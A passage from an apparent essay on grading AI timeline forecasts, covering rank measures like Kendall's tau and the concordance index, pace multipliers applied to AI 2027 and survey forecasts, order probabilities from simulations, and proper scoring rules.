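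Lillelund and colleagues' criticism covers both Ann's case and Cal's. A model that doubles every survival time keeps a high index despite large errors in its predicted times, while one that predicts roughly the average for everybody can have a small mean absolute error and almost no ability to rank. They also point out that none of the common versions of the index is a proper scoring rule.

Defenders of the index reply that it works as a general guide because improvements in it often accompany improvements on other measures. Lillelund and colleagues answer that some models trained only to rank patients have done badly when tested on errors and probabilities. There is even less reason to expect the measures to agree for AI timelines, because an error in the pace makes every date wrong but leaves the order unchanged. The critics still recommend the index for deciding which patients should get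 a scarce resource first, but they recommend measures of error for estimating when something will happen.

### How uncertain the scores are

The 2016 survey's 32 tasks make 496 pairs, but these provide less evidence than 496 independent comparisons would, because the pairs overlap. Each task belongs to 31 pairs, so one badly misplaced task can put 31 pairs in the wrong order. And if the forecaster has correctly put A before B and B before C, then A before C is automatically correct.

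A formula shows how much this matters. If the predicted order is random, and there are no ties, Valz and McLeod, in *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall's τ*, give the variance of tau as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\tau) = \frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}$$

The square root is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of tau from zero when the forecast has no skill. The last column of the table gives the number of independent coin tosses, scored 1 or -1, whose average would have the same standard deviation.

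| Milestones | Pairs | Standard deviation of tau | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.41 | 6 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 32 | 496 | 0.12 | 65 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.07 | 217 |

Ordering 32 milestones provides about as much evidence as 65 independent pairs, or around two per milestone. A random order of 32 milestones would reach a tau of about 0.2 (a concordance index of 0.6) roughly one time in twenty. Unresolved milestones reduce the evidence further.

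The formula describes forecasters with no skill. To put a margin of error around a real score, Therneau and Atkinson use a *jackknife*, which measures how much the index depends on each case. One of their examples has 11 observations and 55 pairs, of which 43 are concordant. The index is 0.78 with a standard error of 0.13, more than twice what 55 independent pairs would give. A 95% interval therefore runs from a little above chance to slightly over 1, the highest possible score. They suggest a transformation that keeps the interval below 1, but it does not help with Ann's score. Leaving out any one of her milestones still gives a perfect score, so the jackknife puts her standard error at zero, even though five milestones can't prove that she never gets an order wrong.

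### A shuffling test

For a small set of milestones, it is more reliable to calculate how often a random guess at the order would score as well as the forecast. Kendall did this in his 1938 paper by comparing one ranking with every possible ranking, and the method extends easily to forecasts with ties and unresolved milestones.

The grader first scores the real forecast, then shuffles the predicted dates among the milestones and keeps the actual arrival dates fixed. For example, the date predicted for the history essay might go to the running robot. The grader scores every possible order in the same way. The share of orders that do at least as well as the real forecast is the probability of getting such a good score by luck, usually called the *p-value*.

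Five milestones have only 120 possible orders. Ann's is the only one with a tau of 1, so her p-value is 1/120, or 0.8%. Fourteen orders have two or fewer discordant pairs, so Ben's p-value is 14/120, or 12%. With rho, only eight orders do as well as his, and his p-value is 7%. Because the p-value depends on the measure, the grader should choose the measure before seeing the results. At the end of year 6, when only nine pairs are comparable, one random order in six would match or beat Ben's index of 0.78. With 32 milestones there are about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ orders, too many to list, but several thousand random shuffles give a good estimate of the p-value.

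Passing this test shows only that the forecaster knew more than someone who matched dates to milestones at random, as almost anyone who follows AI would. Two forecasters should be compared by the difference between their scores on the same milestones, because a low p-value for one and a high p-value for the other does not show that the first is better.

The test also assumes that, without skill, any order is as likely as any other, which can be badly wrong when milestones come in groups. Suppose there are 16 milestones in games and 16 in robotics, and all the games milestones are reached before any of the robotics ones. A forecaster who gives a single date to every games milestone and a single later date to every robotics milestone gets a concordance index of 0.76. Random shuffling would match that score about once in 600 million tries. But the forecaster has shown only that they knew games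 would come first, and could easily have got that right by luck. A better test compares pairs only within each group, as Therneau and Atkinson do in a stratified version of the index. This forecaster would then score 0.5.

Using tau to compare two quantities that drift over time, such as two benchmark scores, can be similarly misleading. According to Weisstein's *Kendall Tau*, Xie and Zhu proved in November 2026 that when the ordinary test is applied to two unrelated random walks (series that move by a random step each time), the chance of a false positive approaches 100% as the walks get longer.

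## Separating a wrong pace from a wrong order

Halving all the waits Ann predicted would make every one of her dates right. No single factor would correct all of Ben's dates, because any factor that improves one makes another worse. A formula can split a forecaster's error exactly into the part that one factor would remove and the parts it would leave.

### The three parts of the error

The split applies to the mean squared error in the logarithms of the waits. (The mean log error used earlier takes the absolute size of each gap, while this version squares it.) Let $x_i = \ln p_i$ be the logarithm of a predicted wait and $y_i = \ln a_i$ the logarithm of the actual one. Write $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for their averages, $s_x$ and $s_y$ for their standard deviations, which measure how spread out they are, and $r$ for the correlation between them. Then

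$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2 = \underbrace{(\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{pace}} + \underbrace{(s_x - s_y)^2}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{2 s_x s_y (1-r)}_{\text{correlation}}$$

This follows because the mean of the squared gaps equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps. That variance is $s_x^2 + s_y^2 - 2 r s_x s_y$, which rearranges into the spread and correlation terms.

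| Forecaster | Pace | Spread | Correlation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Cal | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Someone three years late on every date | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Dividing every predicted wait by the same factor can remove the pace term. The best factor is $e^{\bar{x}-\bar{y}}$, a typical ratio of predicted wait to actual wait. It is also the *pace multiplier*, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed that the forecast described. Ann's is 2 because events came twice as fast as she predicted, so dividing all her waits by 2 brings her pace term to zero. Rescaling any forecast this way leaves its spread and correlation terms unchanged.

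The spread term shows whether the forecaster put the milestones too close together or too far apart, measured by the ratios between their waiting times. Cal's dates have no spread, so nearly all his error is in this term. The forecaster who is three years late on everything also has a little spread error, because three extra years multiply a 2-year wait by 2.5 but a 10-year wait by only 1.3.

Ben's error is entirely in the correlation term. He used the right five numbers (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10), so his average and spread are exactly right, but he assigned four of them to the wrong milestones.

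Meteorologists draw a similar distinction. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists *bias*, the difference between the average forecast and the average outcome, separately from *association*, the strength of the linear relationship between forecasts and outcomes. Because it measures a linear relationship, association is close to order accuracy but not the same.

A correlation of 1 guarantees the right order, but the order can also be right when the correlation is lower. If someone predicts waits of 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 40 years for the five milestones, the order is perfect, so tau is 1, but the correlation is 0.66, almost the same as Ben's 0.65.

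The correlation also depends on which milestones a forecaster reverses. A forecaster who swaps the dates of A and B but gets the rest right has a correlation of 0.70. Swapping D and E gives 0.97, because waits of 8 and 10 years are close in ratio. Tau is 0.8 in both cases.

The correlation term shrinks when the predicted dates are close together, whether or not their order is right. Cal's is zero although he predicted no order, and someone who put the five milestones in reverse order, a day apart, would have a term near zero. A grader should therefore report tau or the concordance index alongside the split. The split also requires an actual date for every milestone, so on a partly resolved forecast it is biased towards early arrivals.

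### Grading *AI 2027* by its pace

The AI Futures Project uses pace multipliers to grade its own scenario. For example, the leading company in the scenario reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two or three months after the scenario's publication in April. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after about six months, so the multiplier is between a third and a half.

The table gives the main results from the February 2026 grading. According to the AI Futures Project, the cutoff was exactly the end of 2025. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems for AI to fix. The coding time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that AI completes with an 80% success rate.

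| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Well behind |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Coding time horizon | Two versions of the curve | | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | | | Behind |
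| Computing power | | Possibly no larger training run than in February 2025 | Mostly on pace |

The overall figure of about 65% therefore averages very different numbers, and it depends on the method of averaging. Averaging over categories gives 58% to 66%, while individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project prefers categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and the group is much more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about the amount itself. That is a sensible reason, but the choice matters, because a step due in 12 months would take 14 months at 84% and almost 21 at 58%.

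The two figures for the time horizon differ because the graph that the group originally published contained an error. Progress was at 0.66 of the pace on that graph, but at 1.04 of the pace in a typical run of the group's model in which AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027. An outsider who took the published graph as the forecast would conclude that AI was well behind, while one who reran the model would conclude that it was on time.

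The scenario's error on the research speed-up was that it started too high. The speed-up is how much faster AI software research goes because researchers have AI to help them. The group wrote the scenario before a METR study on this appeared, and it now thinks its estimate for early 2025 was too high. Its estimate for late 2025 is about what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. The speed-up did grow during 2025, but from a lower starting point than the scenario assumed, so it would be a mistake to grade this as slow progress.

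Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) should also have expected a pace somewhat below 1. *AI 2027* gave their modal dates, which were earlier than their medians, so events would usually run late even if their forecasts were well calibrated.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the rise may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included SWE-bench, one of the slowest items. The research speed-up was still far behind everything else. The largest error was on public attention to AI, where the group's chosen survey showed no progress. The group wonders whether it picked a bad measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year before.

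Individual items also changed pace. Todd notes that *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. If revenue in the scenario kept growing at the rate implied by its two figures, the multiplier for revenue rose from about 1.1 at the end of 2025 to about 1.4 nine months later. The research speed-up may have changed pace even more, since by November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues put AI's contribution to the speed of AI progress five months ahead of the scenario.

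### When different speeds change the order

If every milestone has the same pace multiplier, the order cannot change. If the multipliers differ, two milestones swap places when the ratio of the later one's multiplier to the earlier one's is greater than the ratio of their predicted waits. For example, multipliers of 0.66 and 1.04 differ by a ratio of about 1.6, which is enough to reverse milestones due in 10 and 15 months. They would arrive after about 15.2 and 14.4 months. The same multipliers could not reverse milestones due in 10 and 20 months, because those waits differ by a ratio of 2. A forecast whose milestones are far apart can therefore keep its order despite large differences in pace.

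The best-known claim that *AI 2027* has the order wrong comes from the *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which its creator described on the forum LessWrong in April 2026. Of the 53 predictions it tracks, 14 were confirmed, 3 were ahead of schedule, 10 were on track, 4 were behind, 13 were emerging and 9 were not yet testable. Most capability predictions were running late, but the creator says some risks came early. The main example is Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities by itself. The tracker counts this as about a year early because it matches the model to Agent-2, a fictional AI of early 2027.

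That example depends on which passage of the scenario you pick. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matches the same discovery to an earlier AI, Agent-1, which becomes a good hacker in late 2025 as a side effect of learning to code. On this reading the event was about four months late, and the multiplier is roughly 0.75, close to the scenario's overall pace, compared with about 1.75 on the tracker's reading. FutureSearch points out that a story is hard to evaluate because nobody can measure how many details were right or how close they were.

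The date of grading also creates a selection effect. In April 2026, events predicted for 2025 could be late, but events predicted for 2027 could only be early or not yet due. If a scenario puts most benchmark scores near the beginning and most dangerous abilities further on, a grader who checks it partway through will find late capabilities and early risks, even if both have the same average error. The tracker's counts are also weak evidence for a general pattern, because only seven predictions are ahead or behind schedule.

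Still, some pairs of events seem to have come in the wrong order. In the scenario, AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified well before the Pentagon substantially increases its direct contracts with the leading AI company in early 2026. But Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the SWE-bench record was only about 81% at the end of that year. Whether one contract counts as a substantial increase is debatable. The scenario also has China's government consolidating the country's AI projects in mid-2026, before Agent-2 arrives. By August the AI Futures Project saw no sign of this consolidation, so if Mythos counts as Agent-2, these two events are another discordant pair.

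Both examples compare a technical achievement with a government decision. There is no obvious reason why slow progress on software benchmarks should delay a military contract by the same factor. A single multiplier seems more plausible for milestones that depend on the same few inputs.

### Forecasts that missed in both directions

The AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments, ran a survey that is a cleaner test of a single multiplier, because all the forecasts had the same deadline. It asked 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field, to predict where various measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the results. The last column of the table shows the actual gain over the year divided by the predicted gain. This ratio is only a rough guide to pace, because scores don't rise in straight lines.

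| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
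| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

The middle value is 1.1, so on average these people had the pace about right. Multiplying all their predicted gains by 1.1 would barely improve the forecasts, because some were too high and others too low.

The errors also had different causes. Some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because the scores might suggest that their models were dangerous. The revenue error again came partly from a wrong starting point. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was around $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, while revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8.

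The respondents also underestimated the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their median forecast gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for this risk from medium to high, and it did. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance of the same rise for AI acting autonomously, and both ratings rose.

Most of the longer forecasts in Todd's review were too slow, but by very different factors. The most extreme case is mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, a wait that the researchers expected to last around 29 years took less than two, a multiplier of roughly 17.

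Todd's own forecasts from August 2025 were closer, and they show the same unevenness:

| Forecast | What happened | Approximate multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 | At least 4 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | At least 4 |
| 6-hour coding time horizon (80% success) by the end of 2026 | On track in October 2026 | About 1 |
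| AI helping with 12% of work tasks by 2027 | Possibly on track in October 2026 | About 1 |

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. So someone who concluded from the mathematics results that everything was happening four times as fast as expected, and moved the economic effects forward to match, would have made their forecast worse.

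Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so many of the forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd had misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Under steady progress, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

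The heads of AI companies were the main group who were too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who had taken their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That is a pace multiplier between a third and 1. The advice is good for a reader who wants a rough date, but it doesn't help predict which of two events forecast for the coming year will happen first.

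A smaller set of forecasts shows a problem with order more directly. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra named ten tasks and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which grades them as of 13 August, reports that AI was well ahead of expectations in mathematics, a bit ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on track in making videos and organising events. Overall, Cotra thought that tasks were coming within AI's reach 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

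One of the harder tasks was to write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. Cotra judged that AI had achieved this in spirit because it had settled more than a dozen open questions, although some people doubted that it could explain the results well enough to write the paper. One of the easier tasks was to organise a birthday party for a child and about 20 guests. Cotra could find no documented case of AI doing this, though it may well be able to for someone willing to set up the software and pay for it. If AI cannot yet do it, Cotra had the two tasks in the wrong order, and predicting faster or slower progress overall would not have corrected that.

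### Testing a multiplier on later milestones

A grader can always find a multiplier that fits past errors fairly well, because the formula above picks the best one after the fact. The more important test is whether a multiplier fitted to early milestones improves the predicted dates of later ones. Suppose A and B have just arrived, at the end of year 4, and a grader uses them to correct the forecasts for C, D and E. The grader takes the typical ratio of predicted to actual wait for A and B, then divides the remaining predictions by it.

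| Forecaster | Multiplier from A and B | Corrected waits for C, D, E | Typical factor of error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2.0 | 6, 8, 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 1.0 | 8, 6, 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Cal | 2.1 | 2.8, 2.8, 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Someone three years late on every date | 2.1 | 4.3, 5.3, 6.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Only Ann passes. The correction does not improve Ben's forecast and makes Cal's much worse. Cal's corrected dates for C, D and E are already in the past on the day the grader calculates them, a clear sign that pace was not his problem. The forecaster who is always three years late has almost the same early multiplier as Ann, so a grader can't distinguish a constant delay from a slow pace using early results alone.

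To run this test on a real forecast, the grader should fit the multiplier on every milestone that was *due* by a given date, including those that have not happened yet. A milestone due after 3 months that is still missing after 9 has a multiplier below a third, and leaving it out would make progress look faster than it was. The grader should also check whether the corrected dates are more accurate than the original ones on the later milestones, since the correction is only useful if they are.

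Todd's FrontierMath forecasts pass a rough version of the test. The early result gave a multiplier of at least 4. Todd also predicted a score of 97% in 2030, up to 64 months after the forecast. Dividing that wait by 4 moves the predicted date to around the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% in September. The error within this one benchmark looks very much like a pace error. The same multiplier fails completely on Todd's forecasts for the time horizon and for AI's use at work.

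The results for *AI 2027* are less clear. The February grading implies that the world covered about six months of the scenario in the nine months to the end of 2025. At the same 65% pace, it would have covered between 10 and 11 months by the start of August 2026, but the August grading implies 11 to 14. Progress in the first seven months of 2026 was therefore about 80% to 120% of the scenario's pace, faster than the 65% pace of 2025. The change in the list of items makes this comparison uncertain, but there is other evidence of a speed-up. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to give up all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. FutureSearch reports that METR's time horizon was by then doubling every 4 months, while AI Futures Project had assumed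 5.5.

A constant delay fits the two gradings about as well as a slow pace does. The world was about three months behind the scenario at the end of 2025 and between two and five months behind in August. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, put it only one month behind at the end of September 2025. This suggests that the gap was growing, but that check used a different method.

A constant delay and a slower pace give different dates for the rest of the scenario, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. With a constant three-month delay, this would run from about April 2027 to March 2028. At a pace of 75%, it would run from around August 2027 to the end of 2028. At 65%, the February estimate, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

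The AI Futures Project does not rely on the multiplier alone. In February it expected growth in computing power and the research workforce to slow, and adjusting for this moved the last of those ranges to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August Kokotajlo was encouraged that a 75% pace put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, not far from the dates given by three other methods. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs to those methods. The group acknowledges that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Kokotajlo moved the final forecast only one month earlier to account for the 75% pace.

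Cotra, whose tasks AI was completing ahead of schedule, was also reluctant to bring later milestones forward by the same factor. The ten tasks had to be easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. A multiplier fitted to them may therefore be too high for milestones such as an AI company being better off without its human technical staff than without its AI. Almost every set of milestones that a grader can check early has this problem, because a milestone has to be clearly defined to be easy to check.

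## Forecasting which event comes first

An *order probability* is the chance a forecaster gives that one milestone will arrive before another. Few AI forecasts include one, so graders usually infer the predicted order from the median dates. This treats a forecaster who is almost certain that X comes before Y the same as one who thinks it slightly more likely than not.

The milestone with the earlier median can even be the less likely one to come first. Suppose X has a 51% chance of arriving in year 4 through current methods and otherwise needs a breakthrough that takes until year 20. Y has a 49% chance of arriving in year 3 and otherwise arrives in year 10. X has the earlier median, year 4 rather than year 10. But if the two dates are independent, Y has a 74% chance of coming first, because it does so whenever X needs the breakthrough and 49% of the time when X doesn't.

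With smoother curves, the milestone with the earlier median is usually more likely to come first, but the medians don't show how likely. That also depends on whether the two milestones tend to be early or late together, which readers can't infer from a list of separate dates.

### Why the order can be more certain than the dates

Suppose now that X has a median wait of 5 years and Y has one of 7, and that the logarithm of each wait follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 (a log-normal distribution). X then has an 80% chance of taking between 1.8 and 13.9 years, and Y of taking between 2.5 and 19.5. If the waits are independent, X has a 62% chance of coming first. If their logarithms have a correlation of 0.9, the chance is 83%. The general formula is

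$$P(X \text{ first}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(m_Y/m_X)}{s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

Here $m_X$ and $m_Y$ are the median waits, $s$ is the standard deviation of the log waits, $\rho$ is their correlation, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$.

| Correlation | Chance that X comes first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 |

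The date forecasts for X and Y are identical in every row, so scoring each milestone separately gives these forecasters the same score.

A correlation of 0.9 can arise if each wait is the product of three numbers: the median, a factor for the overall pace of AI progress, and a factor for surprises specific to that milestone. In this example, the pace factor typically multiplies or divides the wait by about 2.1, and the milestone-specific factor by about 1.3. Both milestones share the pace factor, so only the milestone-specific factors can reverse their order. The forecaster can therefore be 83% sure of the order while giving X only a 40% chance of arriving within two years of its median date.

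Computing power and investment are the obvious candidates for a factor shared by many milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post on the group's simulation of AI progress, lists limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy that could slow the growth of these inputs. Any of these limits would probably delay most milestones. In the same post, Kokotajlo expected roughly the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, but a year or two later, which is what someone who believes strongly in a shared pace would expect.

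The assumption fails when milestones have different bottlenecks. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which the median date was 2026 for folding laundry and 2044 for proving publishable theorems. Log-normal curves that roughly match the survey's quartiles give theorems an 8% chance of coming first if the dates are independent. With a correlation of 0.9, the chance is about 0.02%, which is lower by a factor of more than 300. Nobody asked the respondents about the correlation, so any value used for it is an assumption.

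A correlation of 0.9 looks far too high for that pair. More computing power would help with both tasks, but slow progress on robot hands would delay only the laundry. The very uneven pace multipliers of 2025 and 2026 also suggest that mathematics, coding and practical use don't speed up together. A high correlation is much easier to defend for two coding milestones.

### What the 2019 survey tested

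The main question in the 2019 survey was when researchers expected human-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Each respondent also gave dates for three nearer milestones. Zhang and colleagues tested whether respondents who gave later dates for human-level machine intelligence also gave later dates for the milestones, after allowing for some milestones being harder than others.

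Forecast waits for human-level AI had no statistically significant relationship with forecast waits for milestones. The analysis covered 782 milestone forecasts from 266 respondents and used the logarithms of the waits, so a coefficient of 1 would mean that someone who doubled the wait for human-level AI also doubled the wait for a milestone. The estimate was 0.067, with a standard error of 0.165. At that estimate, doubling the wait for human-level AI went with a 5% increase in the wait for a milestone. The margin of error is consistent with no relationship or an increase of up to about 30%, but not with anything close to doubling.

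This is surprising if you think that some AI researchers expect everything soon and others expect everything late. The respondents seem to have disagreed about human-level AI mostly for other reasons, such as different views of how much work would remain after the nearer milestones. Rough guessing could also have hidden a real relationship, since noise in the dates for human-level AI pulls the coefficient towards zero.

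The result is weak evidence of whether each respondent believed in a shared pace, because it compares respondents with one another. Suppose everyone expects the history essay in 8 years, but some think human-level AI will take three times as long, or 24 years, and others think it will take ten times as long, or 80 years. The dates for human-level AI are then unrelated to the dates for the essay. Yet everyone might double both their dates on learning that progress was half as fast as they had thought. Dates can also be related across respondents who don't believe in a shared pace, since pessimists might give late dates for everything while treating each milestone as independent of the others.

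A survey could ask respondents when they would expect human-level AI if the essay milestone arrived ten years later than they predict. Their answers would show whether they think the two are linked. Or it could ask which milestone will come first and how sure they are. Only a record of many arrivals can show whether the milestones are in fact linked.

### Getting order probabilities from a simulation

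A forecaster with many milestones can simulate all the dates together instead of choosing a correlation for each pair. Each run draws one pace for AI progress and a separate surprise for each milestone, which together give a complete set of dates. The probability that X comes first is the share of runs in which it does. The table shows five invented runs for the milestones with medians of 5 and 7 years, where a factor above 1 means a longer wait.

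| Run | Shared factor | X's own factor | Y's own factor | X arrives | Y arrives | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | X |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.75 | 5.2 | 4.2 | Y |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 8.4 | X |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 11.2 | X |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 12.0 | 23.1 | X |

X comes first in four runs out of five, or 80%. Someone who had the two lists of dates but didn't know which dates came from the same run would have to compare every date for X with every date for Y. X is earlier in 15 of those 25 comparisons, or 60%. A group that publishes a separate chart for each milestone therefore leaves out the information readers need to work out the order.

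The AI Futures Model works in this way, with a much more detailed account of what determines the speed of progress. Each run draws values for the model's parameters and produces a single path of AI progress, which gives a date for every milestone. The milestones include a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better than the best human researchers, and an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The definitions don't determine which of these comes first, so a user could estimate the probability of each order by counting the runs in which it occurs. The estimate would be unreliable, because the AI Futures Project describes its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough.

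Most of the other milestones come in a set order, so the gaps between their dates are more interesting than the order. Separate date curves for each milestone cannot give the probability that a gap will be shorter than a given length. With Eli Lifland's parameters, 26% of the model's runs go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and 43% in under three years. Lifland's own estimates, after considering what the model leaves out, were 30% and 60%.

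The dependence between dates in a simulation comes partly from its builders' assumptions. In the AI Futures Model, early coding automation tends to be followed by fast progress. In 17% of all runs, progress accelerates at least as sharply after AI takes over research as in the typical run of the older *AI 2027* model. Among runs in which AI overtakes the best human programmers in 2027, the figure is 35%. Some parameters affect both stages, but the model's builders also chose to correlate the parameters for coding ability and research judgment. Kokotajlo was not sure that the pattern was right, because if automation comes late, companies will already have vast amounts of computing power and could move extremely fast.

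METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Such a shift might not change the order of the milestones on the ladder. For milestones in different fields, though, the accuracy of the order probability depends on the assumed dependence between their dates, and running more simulations doesn't correct a wrong assumption.

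### Scoring order probabilities

The Brier score applies directly to a forecaster's stated order probability, with an outcome of 1 if X came first and 0 if Y did. If X comes first, the forecaster who said 62% scores 0.14 and the one who said 83% scores 0.03. If Y comes first, they score 0.38 and 0.69. One pair is weak evidence of which forecaster was right about the dependence, so the grader averages over many pairs.

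In *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) explain why this method is proper. A grader can take one feature of a set of dates, such as which comes first, and apply a proper score to the forecast of that feature. The resulting score is still proper, and so is a sum of such scores with fixed, non-negative weights.

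Pairs that are still open on the grading day are harder to score, because leaving them out changes which forecast scores best. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, over the next five years, there is a 30% chance that X arrives first, a 10% chance that Y arrives first and a 60% chance that neither arrives. If neither arrives by then, the forecaster thinks Y is twice as likely as X to come first. The overall chance that X comes first is then 30% plus a third of 60%, or 50%. But if the grader counts only pairs settled within the five years, the forecaster should expect X to be first in 30 out of every 40 of them, and so does best by saying 75%.

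The grader can fix this in two good ways. The first is to ask for all three chances (X first, Y first, neither yet) and add up the squared gaps for the three. Every pair then gets a score on the grading day, but a forecaster who misjudges the pace will lose marks on the "neither" part, so the score no longer tests order alone. The second is to ask for the chance that X comes first *if at least one of them arrives within five years*, and score the answer only when that happens. In this example the honest answer is 75%. The second method seems better for separating order from dates, and a simulation can supply the number. In the five runs above, three have an arrival by the end of year 5, and X is first in two of those three.

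The *variogram score*, which Pic and colleagues also discuss, grades the gaps between dates. It compares the actual gap between two milestones, raised to some power, with the forecaster's average for the same quantity. A forecaster who puts every date three years too late is not penalized, because the gaps are still right. If the score is applied to the logarithms of the waits, a pace error is not penalized instead. But the score depends only on the size of a gap, so someone who predicts years 4 and 2 for milestones that arrive in years 2 and 4 gets a perfect score. It is useful for testing dependence, but it can't replace an order score.

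### What a rank score rewards

Many graders will have only dates, and will use tau or the concordance index. These measures are fine for describing an existing forecast but bad for rewarding forecasters, because they depend only on the order of the dates. Forecasters who have another reason to name early dates, such as getting attention, can make all their dates earlier without lowering their score, as long as they keep the same order.

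A rank score can even reward a dishonest order. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, shows this for a measure called the area under the curve, or AUC. It looks at pairs in which one event has happened by a deadline and the other has not, and gives the share in which the forecaster thought the first one more likely. Byrne's example, restated for milestones, has four of them and three possible outcomes:

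| What happens by the deadline | Chance | Score for the honest ranking | Score for putting the third milestone on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first and second | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only the third | 7/16 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the fourth | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 31/48 | 33/48 |

The first and second milestones each have a 50% chance of happening, and the third has a little under 44%, so an honest forecaster ranks the third below them. But the forecaster expects a higher score from moving it to the top, because the AUC divides the number of correct pairs by the total number of pairs. When only the third milestone happens, there are three pairs, so each counts for more than when two milestones happen and there are four. Counting correct pairs without dividing removes this incentive, since the honest ranking gets 2.44 pairs right on average and the dishonest one gets 2.31. The concordance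 index also divides by a number that depends on how many milestones have arrived, and in this example moving the third milestone to the top raises the expected score there too.

Byrne also proves that the AUC encourages an honest ranking if the outcomes are independent. The same holds if the outcomes share a hidden influence, as long as they are independent once its value is known and their order of likelihood is the same at every value. A shared pace that speeds up or slows down all the milestones without reordering them can meet these conditions. The example doesn't meet them, because the first two milestones always come together and never alongside the third. Milestones with different bottlenecks could show a similar but less extreme pattern.

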